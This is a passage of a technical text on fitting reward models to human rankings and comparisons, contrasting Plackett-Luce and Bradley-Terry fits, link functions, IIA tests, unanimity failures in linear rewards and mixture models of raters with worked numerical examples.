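Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, work out what the Plackett-Luce fit matches when there are three options. The condition is similar to the one for Bradley-Terry, where each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins, but here a win means being chosen in the first or second round. A response that wins in neither round is last, so the fit matches how often each response avoids last place. B avoids it with all 100 raters, C with 58 and A with 42.

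The iteration starts with equal strengths, so the model gives each of the three responses a one-third chance of winning the first round and a one-half chance of winning the second if it is still in. A response that a rater ranks first has one win against an expected 1/3, a surplus of 2/3. A response ranked second also has one win, but against an expected 1/3 + 1/2, so its surplus is only 1/6. A response ranked last has no wins and a deficit of 5/6. The drop from second to last is therefore twice the drop from first to second. In Bradley-Terry the two drops are equal, and in the first-choice model the only drop is from first to second.

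The imbalance grows with longer lists. Among K responses, the drop from first to second place is 1/(K−1), and the drops increase down the ranking, reaching 1 between second-last and last. With ten responses, moving from last to second-last is worth nine times as much as moving from second to first. These values are exact only when the scores are equal, but they show the direction of the imbalance in the fit.

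Splitting rankings into pairs instead of fitting them whole can change which response comes first. Suppose 49 raters rank A, B, C and 51 rank C, B, A. A might be an answer that affirms a grieving user's faith, B a vague answer that avoids the subject, and C a secular one. Split into pairs, the rankings give C 102 wins, B 100 and A 98, so Bradley-Terry puts C first. Plackett-Luce, fitted to the whole rankings, puts B first, with a strength of 0.414 against 0.303 for C and 0.283 for A. A model fitted only to first choices would push B's score down without limit, because no rater ranks B first.

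The Bradley-Terry result is close to a tie, with C leading B by less than 0.03 points, and A would come first if two of C's supporters changed sides. The Plackett-Luce result is much firmer, because fitting the model to other splits between the two camps keeps B first until one camp exceeds 60% of the raters. If 59 raters rank C, B, A and 41 rank A, B, C, Plackett-Luce still ranks B above C, even though C is the first choice of 59% of raters and beats B head to head by 59 to 41.

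A developer may want such a compromise, but the rankings do not show that B is a good one. They would be the same whether each camp found B nearly as good as its favourite or nearly as bad as its last choice.

The emphasis on last place also depends on reading the rankings from the top. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* notes that a Plackett-Luce model in which people pick the worst option first and work upwards is a different model. Stata's manual also warns that reversing the order changes more than the signs of the coefficients. If the 51 and 49 rankings are read from the bottom up, B comes last, because the fitted chance of being picked as the worst of the three is 41% for B, 30% for A and 28% for C. In the 100-rater example, B stays first but A moves slightly ahead of C. Bradley-Terry gives the same order in both directions, because "A beats B" and "B loses to A" are the same observation.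 A developer who fits Plackett-Luce therefore makes an assumption about how people rank, and a finished ranking does not record whether the rater started from the top or the bottom.

### When splitting into pairs is harmless

If rankings follow Plackett-Luce, the Bradley-Terry formula is correct for every pair, so both fits converge on the true strengths as the data grow. Treating the pairs from one ranking as independent then affects only the precision of the estimates. If the two fits still disagree in a very large sample, the rankings do not follow Plackett-Luce. In the example with two opposed camps, the fitted model gives B a 41% chance of coming first, although B is first in none of the actual rankings.

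Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, establish which ways of splitting rankings into pairs let the fit recover the options' true strengths. An analyst may weight pairs differently depending on their places in the ranking. For Plackett-Luce data, the fit recovers the true strengths if, for each place, all pairs between it and the places below it have the same weight. Weighting every pair equally satisfies this rule. So does using only the favourite against each of the others, since the remaining pairs all have zero weight. Using only neighbours in the ranking, such as first over second and second over third, breaks the rule because it omits the favourite's win over the third option. If the noise distribution is symmetric, such as the normal, Zhao and Xia recommend weighting every pair equally.

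When the rankings do not follow the model, different permitted weights can give different answers. Zhao and Xia consider two opposite rankings, A, B, C and C, B, A. They give each pair that includes a ranking's first choice a weight of 1/3 and the remaining pair a weight of 1/2. B's win over each rival then counts for 1/2 and its loss for 1/3, so B comes first, with 1.5 times the strength of A or C. With equal weights, all three options would tie. The exact Plackett-Luce fit gives B 1.41 times the strength of the others, so the unequal weights nearly reproduce it. Applied to the 51 and 49 raters, they would also put B ahead of C. A developer could therefore change the target by changing only the weights, with the same raters, rankings and Bradley-Terry formula.

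### Coefficients that change with depth

Economists and marketing researchers studied this problem decades before AI developers trained chatbots on rankings. They usually describe each option by its attributes, such as price, and estimate a coefficient for each attribute, which is its weight in the option's score. If Plackett-Luce is correct, first choices, the top three places and whole rankings should all give the same coefficients, and the lower places only add precision. In one of Yan and Yoo's simulations with five options, whole rankings from 100 people gave coefficients about as precise as first choices from 300.

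Fitting a model to only the top few places assumes that a person likes the unranked options less than the ranked ones, but assumes nothing about the order of the unranked options. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* handles ties higher up the list similarly, by adding the probabilities of all the orders consistent with the tie. When the paper replaced this exact calculation with a common approximation in a survey of physicians, the scores moved closer together and two pairs of neighbouring options swapped places, although neither pair differed significantly in the exact fit.

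Coefficients estimated from real rankings often depend on how many places the analyst uses. Yan and Yoo trace this finding to Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin, who in 1982 also proposed a test for it. Their pooling test compares a fit that uses the same coefficients for every place in the ranking with one that estimates separate coefficients for each place. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the shared coefficients are correct, the statistic should rarely exceed a threshold that depends on the number of extra coefficients in the second fit. An analyst who finds that the coefficients differ for the lower places can drop those places and keep the rest.

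The 100-rater example fails this test by a wide margin. Separate scores for the second round predict every choice perfectly, since B always beats both A and C there, and C always beats A. The statistic is about 121, against a usual threshold of 6. (The threshold is only approximate here, because perfect prediction requires infinite scores.)

Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, found that the coefficients moved steadily towards zero as they added lower places. They proposed a model that multiplies all the coefficients by a scale that depends on the place. The scale is 1 for the first choice, and a scale of 0.5 for the third would mean that a given difference in price affects the third choice half as strongly as the first. Researchers who fitted such models often found that the scale fell with depth. Many concluded that the lower places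 are unreliable because people become tired or uncertain as they work down a list.

Other datasets show changes that a common scale cannot describe. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* uses a survey in which physicians ranked eight life-sustaining treatments by how likely they would be to withdraw each one. The paper estimated one set of scores from the top four places in the 413 usable rankings and another from the rest. The two sets clearly differed, with a test statistic of 74.3 for seven extra scores. The later scores had a standard deviation of 0.767, only slightly below the 0.810 of the early ones, whereas they should have bunched together around zero if the physicians had become careless. Scores for the treatments physicians preferred to withdraw fell, while scores for the others stayed the same or became more negative. Because all scores were relative to antibiotics, the paper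 suggests more simply that the position of antibiotics rose in the later choices.

*Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice* (Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues, 2023) studied longer lists with more at stake, the rankings of kindergarten programmes that San Francisco's school district uses to assign places. The researchers fitted their models to rankings from 5,115 households in 2017–18, who listed about ten programmes each, and tested them on 4,329 households from the following year. One approach estimated separate coefficients for each position in the ranking, with a penalty that kept the coefficients for neighbouring positions similar. This improved predictions of the first choice but did little for later ones.

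A second approach let each programme's score depend on what the family had already listed, and it predicted the lower places much better. A considerable part of the improvement came from the first choice alone. A family that had listed one special education programme, for example, was much more likely to list another, which the standard model could not account for. The lower places therefore contained information about the kind of family choosing. If families had filled them in carelessly, earlier choices would have done little to predict them.

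### Careless raters or a misspecified model

Carelessness is a natural explanation for shrinking coefficients. Ranking ten options is tedious, and few people care much whether an option they dislike comes eighth or ninth. If people choose partly at random in the lower ranks, the coefficients there will be closer to zero, and pooling all the ranks in one fit will pull its coefficients toward zero too.

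Yan and Yoo show that the same pattern can appear when nobody is careless. They consider three options with true scores of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Each simulated person adds random noise to the three scores once and ranks the options correctly by the totals. The simulation differs from Plackett-Luce only in that the noise follows a uniform distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution. The estimated scores are 2.21, 1.27 and 0 from first choices alone, and 1.85, 0.88 and 0 from whole rankings.

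Among the people who put the middle option first, the first-choice scores imply that the best option should beat the worst 90% of the time, but it does so only 80% of the time. The gap arises because these people passed over the best option when their noise was unfavourable to it, and that same noise affects their second choice. Under the Gumbel distribution, the effects of this selection cancel exactly, so a logit model can treat the second choice as a new first choice among the remaining options. Under other distributions, the effects generally do not cancel. An analyst who wrongly assumes Gumbel noise will find that second choices favour the better option less than the model predicts, and may blame the respondents.

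The pooling test has the same problem. Yan and Yoo drew 10,000 samples for each of several noise distributions and sample sizes. The test should wrongly reject shared coefficients 5% of the time, and with Gumbel noise it did so in 5% to 6% of samples. With uniform noise, it rejected them in 22% of samples of 100 people, 55% of samples of 300 and 79% of samples of 500. The estimated scale for the second choice averaged between 0.65 and 0.68, although the simulated people were as reliable in their second choices as in their first. A larger survey would therefore make an analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion that people made their second choices carelessly. Yan and Yoo suggest that the test is better suited to checking the logit assumption than the quality of the rankings.

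These simulations show that a misspecified model can cause the pattern, but not what caused it in real surveys. In *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues looked for evidence by fitting both logit and probit models to the same rankings. The probit model assumes normal noise and accounts for a person's second choice depending on the same noise as the first. The shrinkage should appear in both models if carelessness causes it, but mostly disappear under probit if the logit assumption is the cause.

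This reasoning was first checked on simulated rankings of eight options. With normal, uniform or logistic noise, the logit coefficients shrank as the fit included more places from each ranking, while the probit coefficients stayed much more stable. With Gumbel noise, the logit coefficients were stable and the probit coefficients grew. The probit model was thus less sensitive to the type of noise in these tests, but it too can produce false trends.

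The researchers then analysed two surveys. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The researchers found a significant change of scale at three of the four lower places with the logit model, but none with the probit model. Nair and colleagues take this as very strong evidence against careless ranking. But with only 91 students, a modest decline in reliability could easily escape detection, and the probit estimates did point towards lower reliability further down the list.

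The second survey had 903 responses from public light bus operators in Hong Kong, who each ranked four hypothetical buses. Here the probit model also found a significant decline in scale, but a much smaller one than the logit model did. Carelessness, or something like it, seems to have been real in this survey, and the logit model exaggerated it. Allowing a separate scale for each place in the ranking improved the logit model's overall fit in both surveys, but did not help predict which option people ranked last. A developer who wants an AI system to avoid the responses people like least therefore has reason to be wary of this correction.

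Differences between respondents are another explanation, and one that matters more for AI responses. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* notes that such differences can look like changes between early and late choices even if each person's preferences stay the same. The 100-rater example is an extreme case. A's 42 supporters choose it in the first round, so only the 58 raters who like it least judge it in the second, and none of them choose it. The pooling test rejects shared scores because the group judging A changes between rounds, not because anyone has changed their mind or stopped paying attention.

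The second choices reverse the order because everyone who does not rank B first ranks it second. Careless second choices would not have had this effect. If the 100 raters had chosen their favourites sincerely and then split evenly at random between the other two responses, Plackett-Luce would have given A a strength of 0.386, C 0.327 and B 0.287. These strengths are closer together than the first-choice shares of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, but the order is the same.

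In the two surveys that Nair and colleagues analysed, the evidence suggests that coefficients shrank mainly because the model was misspecified, with some real decline in reliability among the bus operators. Discarding the lower places is therefore a poor default, because it removes not only any careless answers but also the evidence that B is acceptable to everyone and that A is the last choice of 58 raters. An alternative is the estimator that Yan and Yoo (2019) developed in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*, which does not specify a noise distribution. With full rankings, but not partial ones, it also allows tastes to vary between people. However, halving its typical error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a standard fit.

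### Shrinkage and changed ratios

If all the scores shrink by the same factor, their order stays the same. A policy trained on the smaller scores would lean less strongly towards the top response, but the developer could correct this by raising the tilt strength β. Changes in the ratios between scores or coefficients are more serious, because adjusting β cannot undo them.

Both kinds of change occur in Yan and Yoo's example with uniform noise, where the true gaps between neighbouring options are equal. Fitting first choices gives a gap of 0.94 between the best and middle options and 1.27 between the middle and worst. Fitting whole rankings gives 0.96 and 0.88, so one gap grows slightly while the other shrinks by almost a third. The whole-ranking fit comes closer to the true ratio here, but it predicts first choices less well. The best option is the favourite of 66.7% of the simulated people.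 The first-choice fit reproduces this share exactly, while the whole-ranking (Plackett-Luce) fit predicts 64.9%. Which fit is better depends on whether the analyst wants the underlying scores or the share of people who will choose each option.

When attributes determine the scores, a change in the ratio between their coefficients can reverse a preference. Yan and Yoo built another simulation from a real survey about electricity suppliers, with 1,195 simulated people who each ranked four contracts. With uniform noise, the average coefficients for a well-known supplier and for each extra cent per kilowatt-hour were 1.135 and −0.638 using first choices, and 0.860 and −0.532 using whole rankings. Dividing one coefficient by the other gives the extra price at which people would be indifferent between a well-known supplier and an unknown one. That price is 1.78 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first-choice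 fit and 1.62 cents in the whole-ranking fit.

Suppose a well-known supplier charges 1.7 cents more than an unknown one and the contracts are otherwise identical. The first-choice fit ranks the well-known supplier higher, and the whole-ranking fit ranks it lower. The whole-ranking fit is correct here, because the true coefficients imply that customers prefer the well-known supplier only if it charges less than 1.66 cents extra. The same kind of reversal can happen in reward models because they also score many responses with shared parameters. If the estimated value of warmth falls by more than the estimated value of brevity, a warm but long response can drop below a short one it used to outrank.

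Small reversals can also be statistical noise. For the Dutch students, the Gameboy scored slightly above the Gamecube under the logit model (0.09 against 0.05) but below it under the probit model (−0.23 against 0.00). The standard errors in Nair and colleagues' supplement are about 0.3, so neither model establishes which platform the students preferred. An analyst should check whether a reversal is larger than the uncertainty in the scores before attributing it to the choice of model.

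Shrinkage cannot explain the large reversal in the 100-rater example, where A leads B by 0.52 points in the first-choice fit but trails it by 0.85 in the Plackett-Luce fit. Shrinkage multiplies a lead by a positive factor, which cannot turn it into a deficit. If the 100 raters represent a larger population, collecting more rankings from it would make both results more precise but would not bring them closer together.

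## Changing the assumption about noise

The fits described so far use the logistic curve, which follows from independent Gumbel noise. A developer can assume another kind of noise, or estimate the curve from the data, without changing the rest of the model. For comparisons between two responses, this usually rescales the scores and seldom reorders them. Assuming that the noise is independent causes larger errors, and changing the curve does not remove that assumption.

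### What each curve assumes

According to the lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling*, the logit model assumes that noise is independent, follows a Gumbel distribution, and has the same variance for every option. A basic probit model changes only the distribution, from Gumbel to normal. If we scale the probit model's normal curve to match the slope of the logit model's logistic curve at zero, the two give similar probabilities for small score gaps. At a gap of one, the better response has a 73.1% chance of being chosen under the logistic curve and 73.5% under the normal curve. But at a gap of five, raters pick the worse response about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic curve and once in 1,150 under the normal curve. Choosing between the models therefore means deciding how often people pick a response that scores far lower, whether by mistake or from unusual taste.

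Learning the curve from the data avoids that decision, but the same curve still applies to every pair. Using it means assuming that opinions about a divisive answer vary no more than opinions about a bland one.

### Why only the logistic curve gives Borda scores

Let F be any link function, F′ its slope and t the score gap r(y) − r(z). When y beats z, the penalty is −log F(t), which changes with r(y) at the rate −F′(t)/F(t). When y loses, the penalty is −log(1 − F(t)), which changes at the rate F′(t)/(1 − F(t)). If y won a share p of its n comparisons with z, these rates add up to n × w(t) × (F(t) − p), where

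w(t) = F′(t) / (F(t) × (1 − F(t)))

At the best fit, the sum over all of y's opponents is zero:

sum over z of n × w(t) × (predicted share − actual share) = 0

The logistic curve has the slope σ(t) × (1 − σ(t)), so its weight w is always 1. Predicted wins therefore equal actual wins, and the Borda result follows. Only logistic curves have a constant weight, because F′ = c × F × (1 − F) has no other solutions that pass through 50% at a gap of zero. The constant c sets the curve's scale.

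The normal curve gives lopsided pairs more weight than even ones. An error on a pair with a predicted 80–20 split counts 1.10 times as much as the same error on an even pair, and at 98–2 it counts 1.55 times as much. Under the Cauchy distribution, which has very long tails, these weights fall to 0.54 and 0.05. If large upsets are common, as this distribution assumes, a lopsided result carries little information about the exact gap between the two options.

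### When the order changes

Suppose each response has its own score and is compared with every other response equally often. If y beats z, and does at least as well as z against every other response, then y gets the higher score under both the logistic and the normal curve. If a fit scored z as high as y or higher, raising y's score or lowering z's would reduce the penalty. The same argument works for any curve whose penalty is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as the gap between the scores grows.

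The order of y and z can therefore change only if y does better against some opponents and z does better against others. A single set of scores never produces this pattern, whatever the curve, but pooling raters who disagree often does. In the 100-rater example, B does better against every opponent and stays first. A and C have mixed records, so they could swap places, but no vote is lopsided enough to make that happen. The probit scores are −0.14 for A, 0.21 for B and −0.08 for C, each about 0.62 times the Bradley-Terry reward.

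A reversal needs both disagreement and a lopsided pair. Suppose 61 raters rank three other responses H, G, K, another 20 rank them G, H, K, and 19 rank them G, K, H. H beats G by 61 to 39 and K by 81 to 19, for 142 wins. G beats K by 100 to 0 and has 139 wins. The logistic fit puts H ahead by 0.05 points. The normal curve gives more weight to G's unanimous win and puts G ahead by 0.01, although 61 raters rank H first. Both leads are well within the sampling error for 100 raters, but with the same proportions in a large enough population, both would exceed it.

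Even if the order stays the same, the gaps may not all change by the same factor. Under the logistic curve, a 99% win rate requires a gap 11.3 times as large as a 60% win rate does. Under the normal curve, the factor is 9.2. As with the ranking fits, adjusting the tilt strength β cannot undo a change in these ratios. After training, the logistic version will favour near-unanimous winners more strongly, relative to narrow ones, than the normal version will.

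### Near-identical responses and IIA

When raters choose among three or more responses, whether the noise is independent across responses matters more than the shape of its distribution. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a direct answer to a cautious one, and the developer adds a paraphrase of the direct answer that raters like exactly as much. The 60 raters split evenly between the two direct versions, so each version gets 30 first choices and the cautious answer gets 40.

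The logit model cannot fit the choices from both menus. When fitted to the original comparison, it gives the direct answer a strength of 0.6 and the cautious one 0.4. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the paraphrase adds another 0.6, so the model predicts that 75% of raters will choose a direct answer, when 60% actually do. When fitted instead to first choices from the larger menu, the model ranks the cautious answer first and predicts that only 43% of raters would prefer each direct answer to it head-to-head.

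Independent normal noise would not solve the problem with paraphrases. If three responses have equal scores and independent noise from the same distribution, each is chosen a third of the time by symmetry, even if two of them are paraphrases. The model needs correlated noise or a mixture of rater types to represent that raters who like one paraphrase tend to like the other.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences over text violate IIA and that standard training can therefore favour responses people do not prefer. Showing raters four responses instead of two is enough to cause serious failures. The paper also finds failures on ordinary pairwise data with two alternative training algorithms, so collecting only pairs does not fully protect against them.

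### Testing IIA

McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed a way to check the assumption. The analyst fits a logit model to all the choices, then removes one option, along with the choices of everyone who picked it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of coefficients should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

(b₂ − b₁)ᵀ × (V₂ − V₁)⁻¹ × (b₂ − b₁)

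where b₁ and V₁ are the coefficients and their covariance matrix from the full menu, and b₂ and V₂ are those from the reduced menu. Suppose a model has one coefficient, for the warmth of a response. It is 0.50 on the full menu, with a standard error of 0.05, and 0.70 on the reduced menu, with a standard error of 0.08. The statistic is 0.20² / (0.08² − 0.05²), or about 10.3. The usual threshold for one coefficient is 3.84, so the test rejects IIA.

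The test depends on coefficients that several options share, so it cannot detect a violation of IIA if all raters see the same menu and each response has its own score. In the 100-rater example, removing A and the 42 raters who chose it leaves 33 choices for C and 25 for B, the same odds as before. But if those 42 raters chose again, all of them would pick B, giving B 67 choices and C 33. So to check IIA on a single prompt, a developer needs rankings, or some raters who see a smaller menu.

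McFadden and Hausman also proposed comparing the logit with a more general model, the nested logit, which groups similar options. A parameter λ controls how far grouped options count as separate. At λ = 1 the model is the ordinary logit, so the analyst can test whether λ differs from 1. In the example with the paraphrase, the two direct answers have a joint strength of 0.6 × 2^λ. Their predicted share is 75% at λ = 1 and 68% at λ = 0.5, and it approaches the true 60% as λ nears zero. The analyst must decide which responses to group before fitting the model.

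### Predictions from lopsided comparisons

Raters never compare most pairs of responses, so a reward model has to infer those preferences from other comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply:

odds(X over Y) = odds(X over T) × odds(T over Y)

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that such predictions become unstable when the known preferences are nearly unanimous. Suppose T is a terrible answer that loses to X 99% of the time and to Y 98% of the time. The predicted odds of X over Y are then 99/49, so X should win 67% of comparisons. This prediction depends entirely on how rarely each response loses to T. If X's win rate against T were 98.01% instead of 99%, the prediction would fall to 50%. If it were 99.99%, the prediction would rise to 99.5%. (The paper gives 96% for the last case, but its formula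 gives 99.5%.) A few mislabelled comparisons or a different random seed could cause such a change.

If p is the probability that X beats T and q the probability that T beats Y, the prediction for X over Y changes with p at the rate

q(1 − q) / (1 − p − q + 2pq)²

In the example, the rate is about 22, so a change of 0.1 percentage points in p moves the prediction by about two percentage points. For the rate to exceed some number M greater than 1, q must be below 1/(1 + M) and p must be close enough to 1, or the reverse. For M = 20, q must be below 4.8%, and when q is 2%, p must be above 98.8%. In the reverse case, X and Y both nearly always lose to an outstanding response.

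These conditions cover a small part of the possible combinations of p and q. If p and q were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the rate would exceed 2 about 7% of the time and exceed 10 about 0.3%. Comparisons between good answers and obviously bad ones fall in that small part by design.

Changing the link function does not remove the problem. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity can be arbitrarily large for any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1. Under the normal curve, increasing X's win rate from 98.01% to 99.99% still raises the prediction from 50% to 95%. They also argue that Plackett-Luce models of three or more options are more robust because the sensitive region is smaller, but that result concerns the probabilities of whole rankings. Plackett-Luce gives the same probability as Bradley-Terry for any one pair, so predicting X against Y from their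 records against T is just as fragile. Collecting direct comparisons between X and Y is a more reliable remedy.

To see whether trained systems behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, one animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons. The second beat a third in a share that varied from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some of these swings occurred outside the region the theory identifies, so the experiment supports the general concern more than the exact formula. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and optimization difficulties may explain the mismatch.

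### Learning the curve from the data

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Nathan Kallus leaves the link function unspecified and estimates the policy directly. For the trained policy, the log of the ratio of a response's new probability to its starting probability equals β times its reward, plus a constant for the prompt. Subtracting these logs for two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant and leaves β times the reward gap. Kallus assumes only that the chance of preferring one response to the other is a non-decreasing function of this difference. DPO uses the same difference but fixes the function as the logistic curve.

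The developer cannot determine the scale of the rewards from the data, because doubling every reward gap and stretching the curve to match leaves all the predictions unchanged. The developer therefore sets a limit on how far the policy may drift from its starting distribution, and adjusts the tilt strength after training to reach that limit. With the limit fixed, the scale of the rewards no longer affects the policy.

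The ratios between gaps still matter, and recovering them takes at least three responses and sufficiently varied comparisons. With only two responses, an opposite distortion of the curve could hide any increasing distortion of the gap. With three, the gaps must add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. Squaring these gaps would give 1, 1 and 4, which no set of scores can produce. In a rich enough dataset, only multiplying every gap by the same number keeps all such sums consistent.

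The theory also assumes that the developer's class of policies contains the best one, and that the comparisons cover the responses the starting policy would generate. Most importantly for an alignment target, it assumes that everyone shares one reward function and that the noise does not depend on the prompt or the responses. The 100-rater example violates this assumption because no single set of scores matches all three head-to-head votes under any strictly increasing curve. A free curve can correct a wrong assumption about noise but cannot represent groups who rank the responses differently.

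Kallus develops three ways to train the policy:

- **Profiling** finds the best-fitting non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy. It converges on the right policy as data grow, but small changes in the policy can change the fit abruptly, which makes training difficult.
- **Orthogonalizing** estimates the curve by smoothing the observed choices. Errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
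- **Ranking** avoids estimating the curve. It looks for a policy whose predicted gaps are larger in comparisons that the first response won than in those it lost. The practical version resembles DPO, but applies the logistic penalty to the summed gaps of two comparisons at a time.

The first experiment used simulated preferences over ten actions, with 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs. The true curve was an average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. Without a shift, a reward gap of 0.5 gave the better action an 88% chance of winning. With the largest shift, 1.5, that chance was 51%, and it rose steeply once the gap passed 1. All the methods did well without a shift. As the shift grew, average reward fell for DPO and for the ranking method, which also uses a logistic penalty. Orthogonalizing did best throughout. Profiling's average reward was lower but stayed roughly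 level.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts. An existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and the same family of curves generated the choices. DPO again deteriorated as the shift grew, and the new methods held up better. This time the ranking method was the most stable, while the other two were noisy. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because there were only four runs. Both experiments simulated a single shared reward, so they measure robustness to assuming the wrong curve, not to disagreement among raters.

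### A failure that no curve repairs

If every rater prefers one response to another, a reward model should score it higher. When each response has its own score and all pairs are equally common, the convex fits described above guarantee this, because the preferred response wins the comparison between the two and does at least as well against every other response.

The guarantee fails for linear reward models, which are weighted sums of fixed features, because they score every response with the same weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting such a model can reverse a unanimous preference. Their result covers any convex penalty that never falls as the model's disagreement with a rater grows, provided that the penalty is lower at some score gap than at a gap of zero. This includes the penalties based on the logistic and normal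 curves, and the hinge loss, a common machine learning penalty that is not based on a noise distribution. Strictly convex penalties can also reverse a unanimous preference, even if they sometimes fall as disagreement grows.

Their construction is easier to follow with named features. Suppose each response has a level of detail and a level of warmth:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
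| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |

Seventy percent of raters value detail and warmth equally, so they rank P, Q, R. The other 30% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth, so they rank R, Q, P. All three pairs split 70–30, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, with Q halfway between P and R. Detail alone reproduces this spacing, so the fitted weight on warmth is zero. Because the even spacing follows from the symmetry of the votes, every strictly convex penalty that has a best fit gives the same result.

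A fourth response, S, is almost identical to R, with a detail of −0.01 and a warmth of 0.02. The majority prefers S to R because it gains more warmth than it loses in detail, and the minority prefers S because it has less detail. But the reward model gives positive weight to detail and none to warmth, so it scores S below R. To keep the votes balanced, the example also includes near-copies of P and Q, each with 0.01 less detail. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all six responses gives weights of about 0.56 for detail and 0.02 for warmth, and S still scores lower than R. The unanimous preference for S over R barely affects the fit because the two responses differ so little.

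More flexible reward models can fail too. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and, within suitable limits on the parameters, to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. The paper's examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. On any fixed dataset, a sufficiently flexible model could avoid the problem by giving each response its own score, but those scores would provide little information about responses outside the dataset. Reward models share parameters across responses so that they can generalize to new ones.

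Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights, which means that fitting some comparisons well leaves others fitted poorly. Disagreement among raters keeps the weights from growing, because a large gap in scores is heavily penalized for each rater who preferred the lower-scored option. The fit therefore favors comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features, and a unanimous comparison may be rare and involve only small differences. An explicit limit on the size of the weights can have the same effect with only one rater.

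Unanimity is unlikely with thousands of raters, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the voters can also be a few written principles. A response could then receive a lower reward than another despite being more helpful and less toxic. Halpern and colleagues consider the result important even if perfect agreement is rare, because every standard voting rule respects unanimity in the classical setting.

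Training on majority labels does not restore unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee it using only the direction of each majority vote. They propose a rule that also uses the unanimous preferences and fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins.

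Changing the data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that ordinary training of a linear reward respects unanimity when the differences between compared responses all have the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space, though real comparisons seldom meet these conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure of how far a developer's existing data is from allowing a linear reward to respect both unanimity and consistent majorities. The measure is zero exactly when some linear reward respects both, but ordinary training may still produce a different one.

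## Fitting a mixture when raters want different things

A mixture model can represent groups of raters who rank the same responses in opposite orders. However, it has more parameters to estimate, and many preference datasets do not contain enough information to estimate them.

### A few types of rater

A mixture of separate types is also called a latent-class model, because the dataset does not record each rater's type. With two types, whose population shares are w and 1 − w, the probability of rater i's answers is:

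P(answers of i) = w × P₁(answers of i) + (1 − w) × P₂(answers of i)

P₁ and P₂ are ordinary choice formulas, such as Plackett-Luce, each with its own scores. If a rater made several choices, P₁ is the product of the probabilities of those choices under type 1, because the rater's type stays the same. Fitting the model means finding the shares and scores that maximize the product of all the raters' mixture probabilities.

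The usual method is expectation-maximization, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, apply to mixtures of Plackett-Luce models. It alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current shares and scores to compute the probability that each rater belongs to type 1, which is g = w × P₁ / (w × P₁ + (1 − w) × P₂).
2. Set w to the average of g over all raters. Then refit both types' scores to the whole dataset, giving each rater a weight of g in the fit for type 1 and 1 − g in the fit for type 2.

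In the 100-rater example, suppose the two types start with equal shares. Type 1 starts with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, and type 2 with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ranking A, B, C then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.3 under type 1 and 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.075 under type 2, so a rater who gave it has an 80% probability of belonging to type 1. That probability is 20% for raters who ranked C, B, A and 29% for those who ranked B, C, A. After one refit, the three probabilities become 92%, 9% and 13%, and further rounds move them towards 100%, 0% and 0%.

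In the final fit, 42% of the raters belong to a type that always ranks A first, B second and C third. The other 58% belong to a type that always puts A last and prefers C to B 57% of the time. This fit reproduces all three counts exactly, which the single Plackett-Luce model could not.

Even so, the second type could be two groups with firm preferences, of 33 and 25 raters, rather than one group that wavers between B and C. A model with three types fits equally well, and one ranking per rater isn't enough to tell which description is right.

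### A continuous spread of tastes

Mixed logit replaces the separate types with a continuous distribution. Each response has measured features, such as warmth and length, and each rater has a personal coefficient for every feature. The probability of a choice is the logit probability averaged over the distribution of coefficients:

P(A over B) = average over coefficients v of σ(v · (x(A) − x(B)))

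Here x(A) lists A's features, and the dot means multiplying each coefficient by the matching difference in features and adding the results. If the coefficient on warmth is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of raters prefer less warmth. The average probability rarely has a simple formula, so software estimates it by drawing many sets of coefficients at random and averaging the resulting probabilities. It then adjusts the mean and spread of the distribution to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

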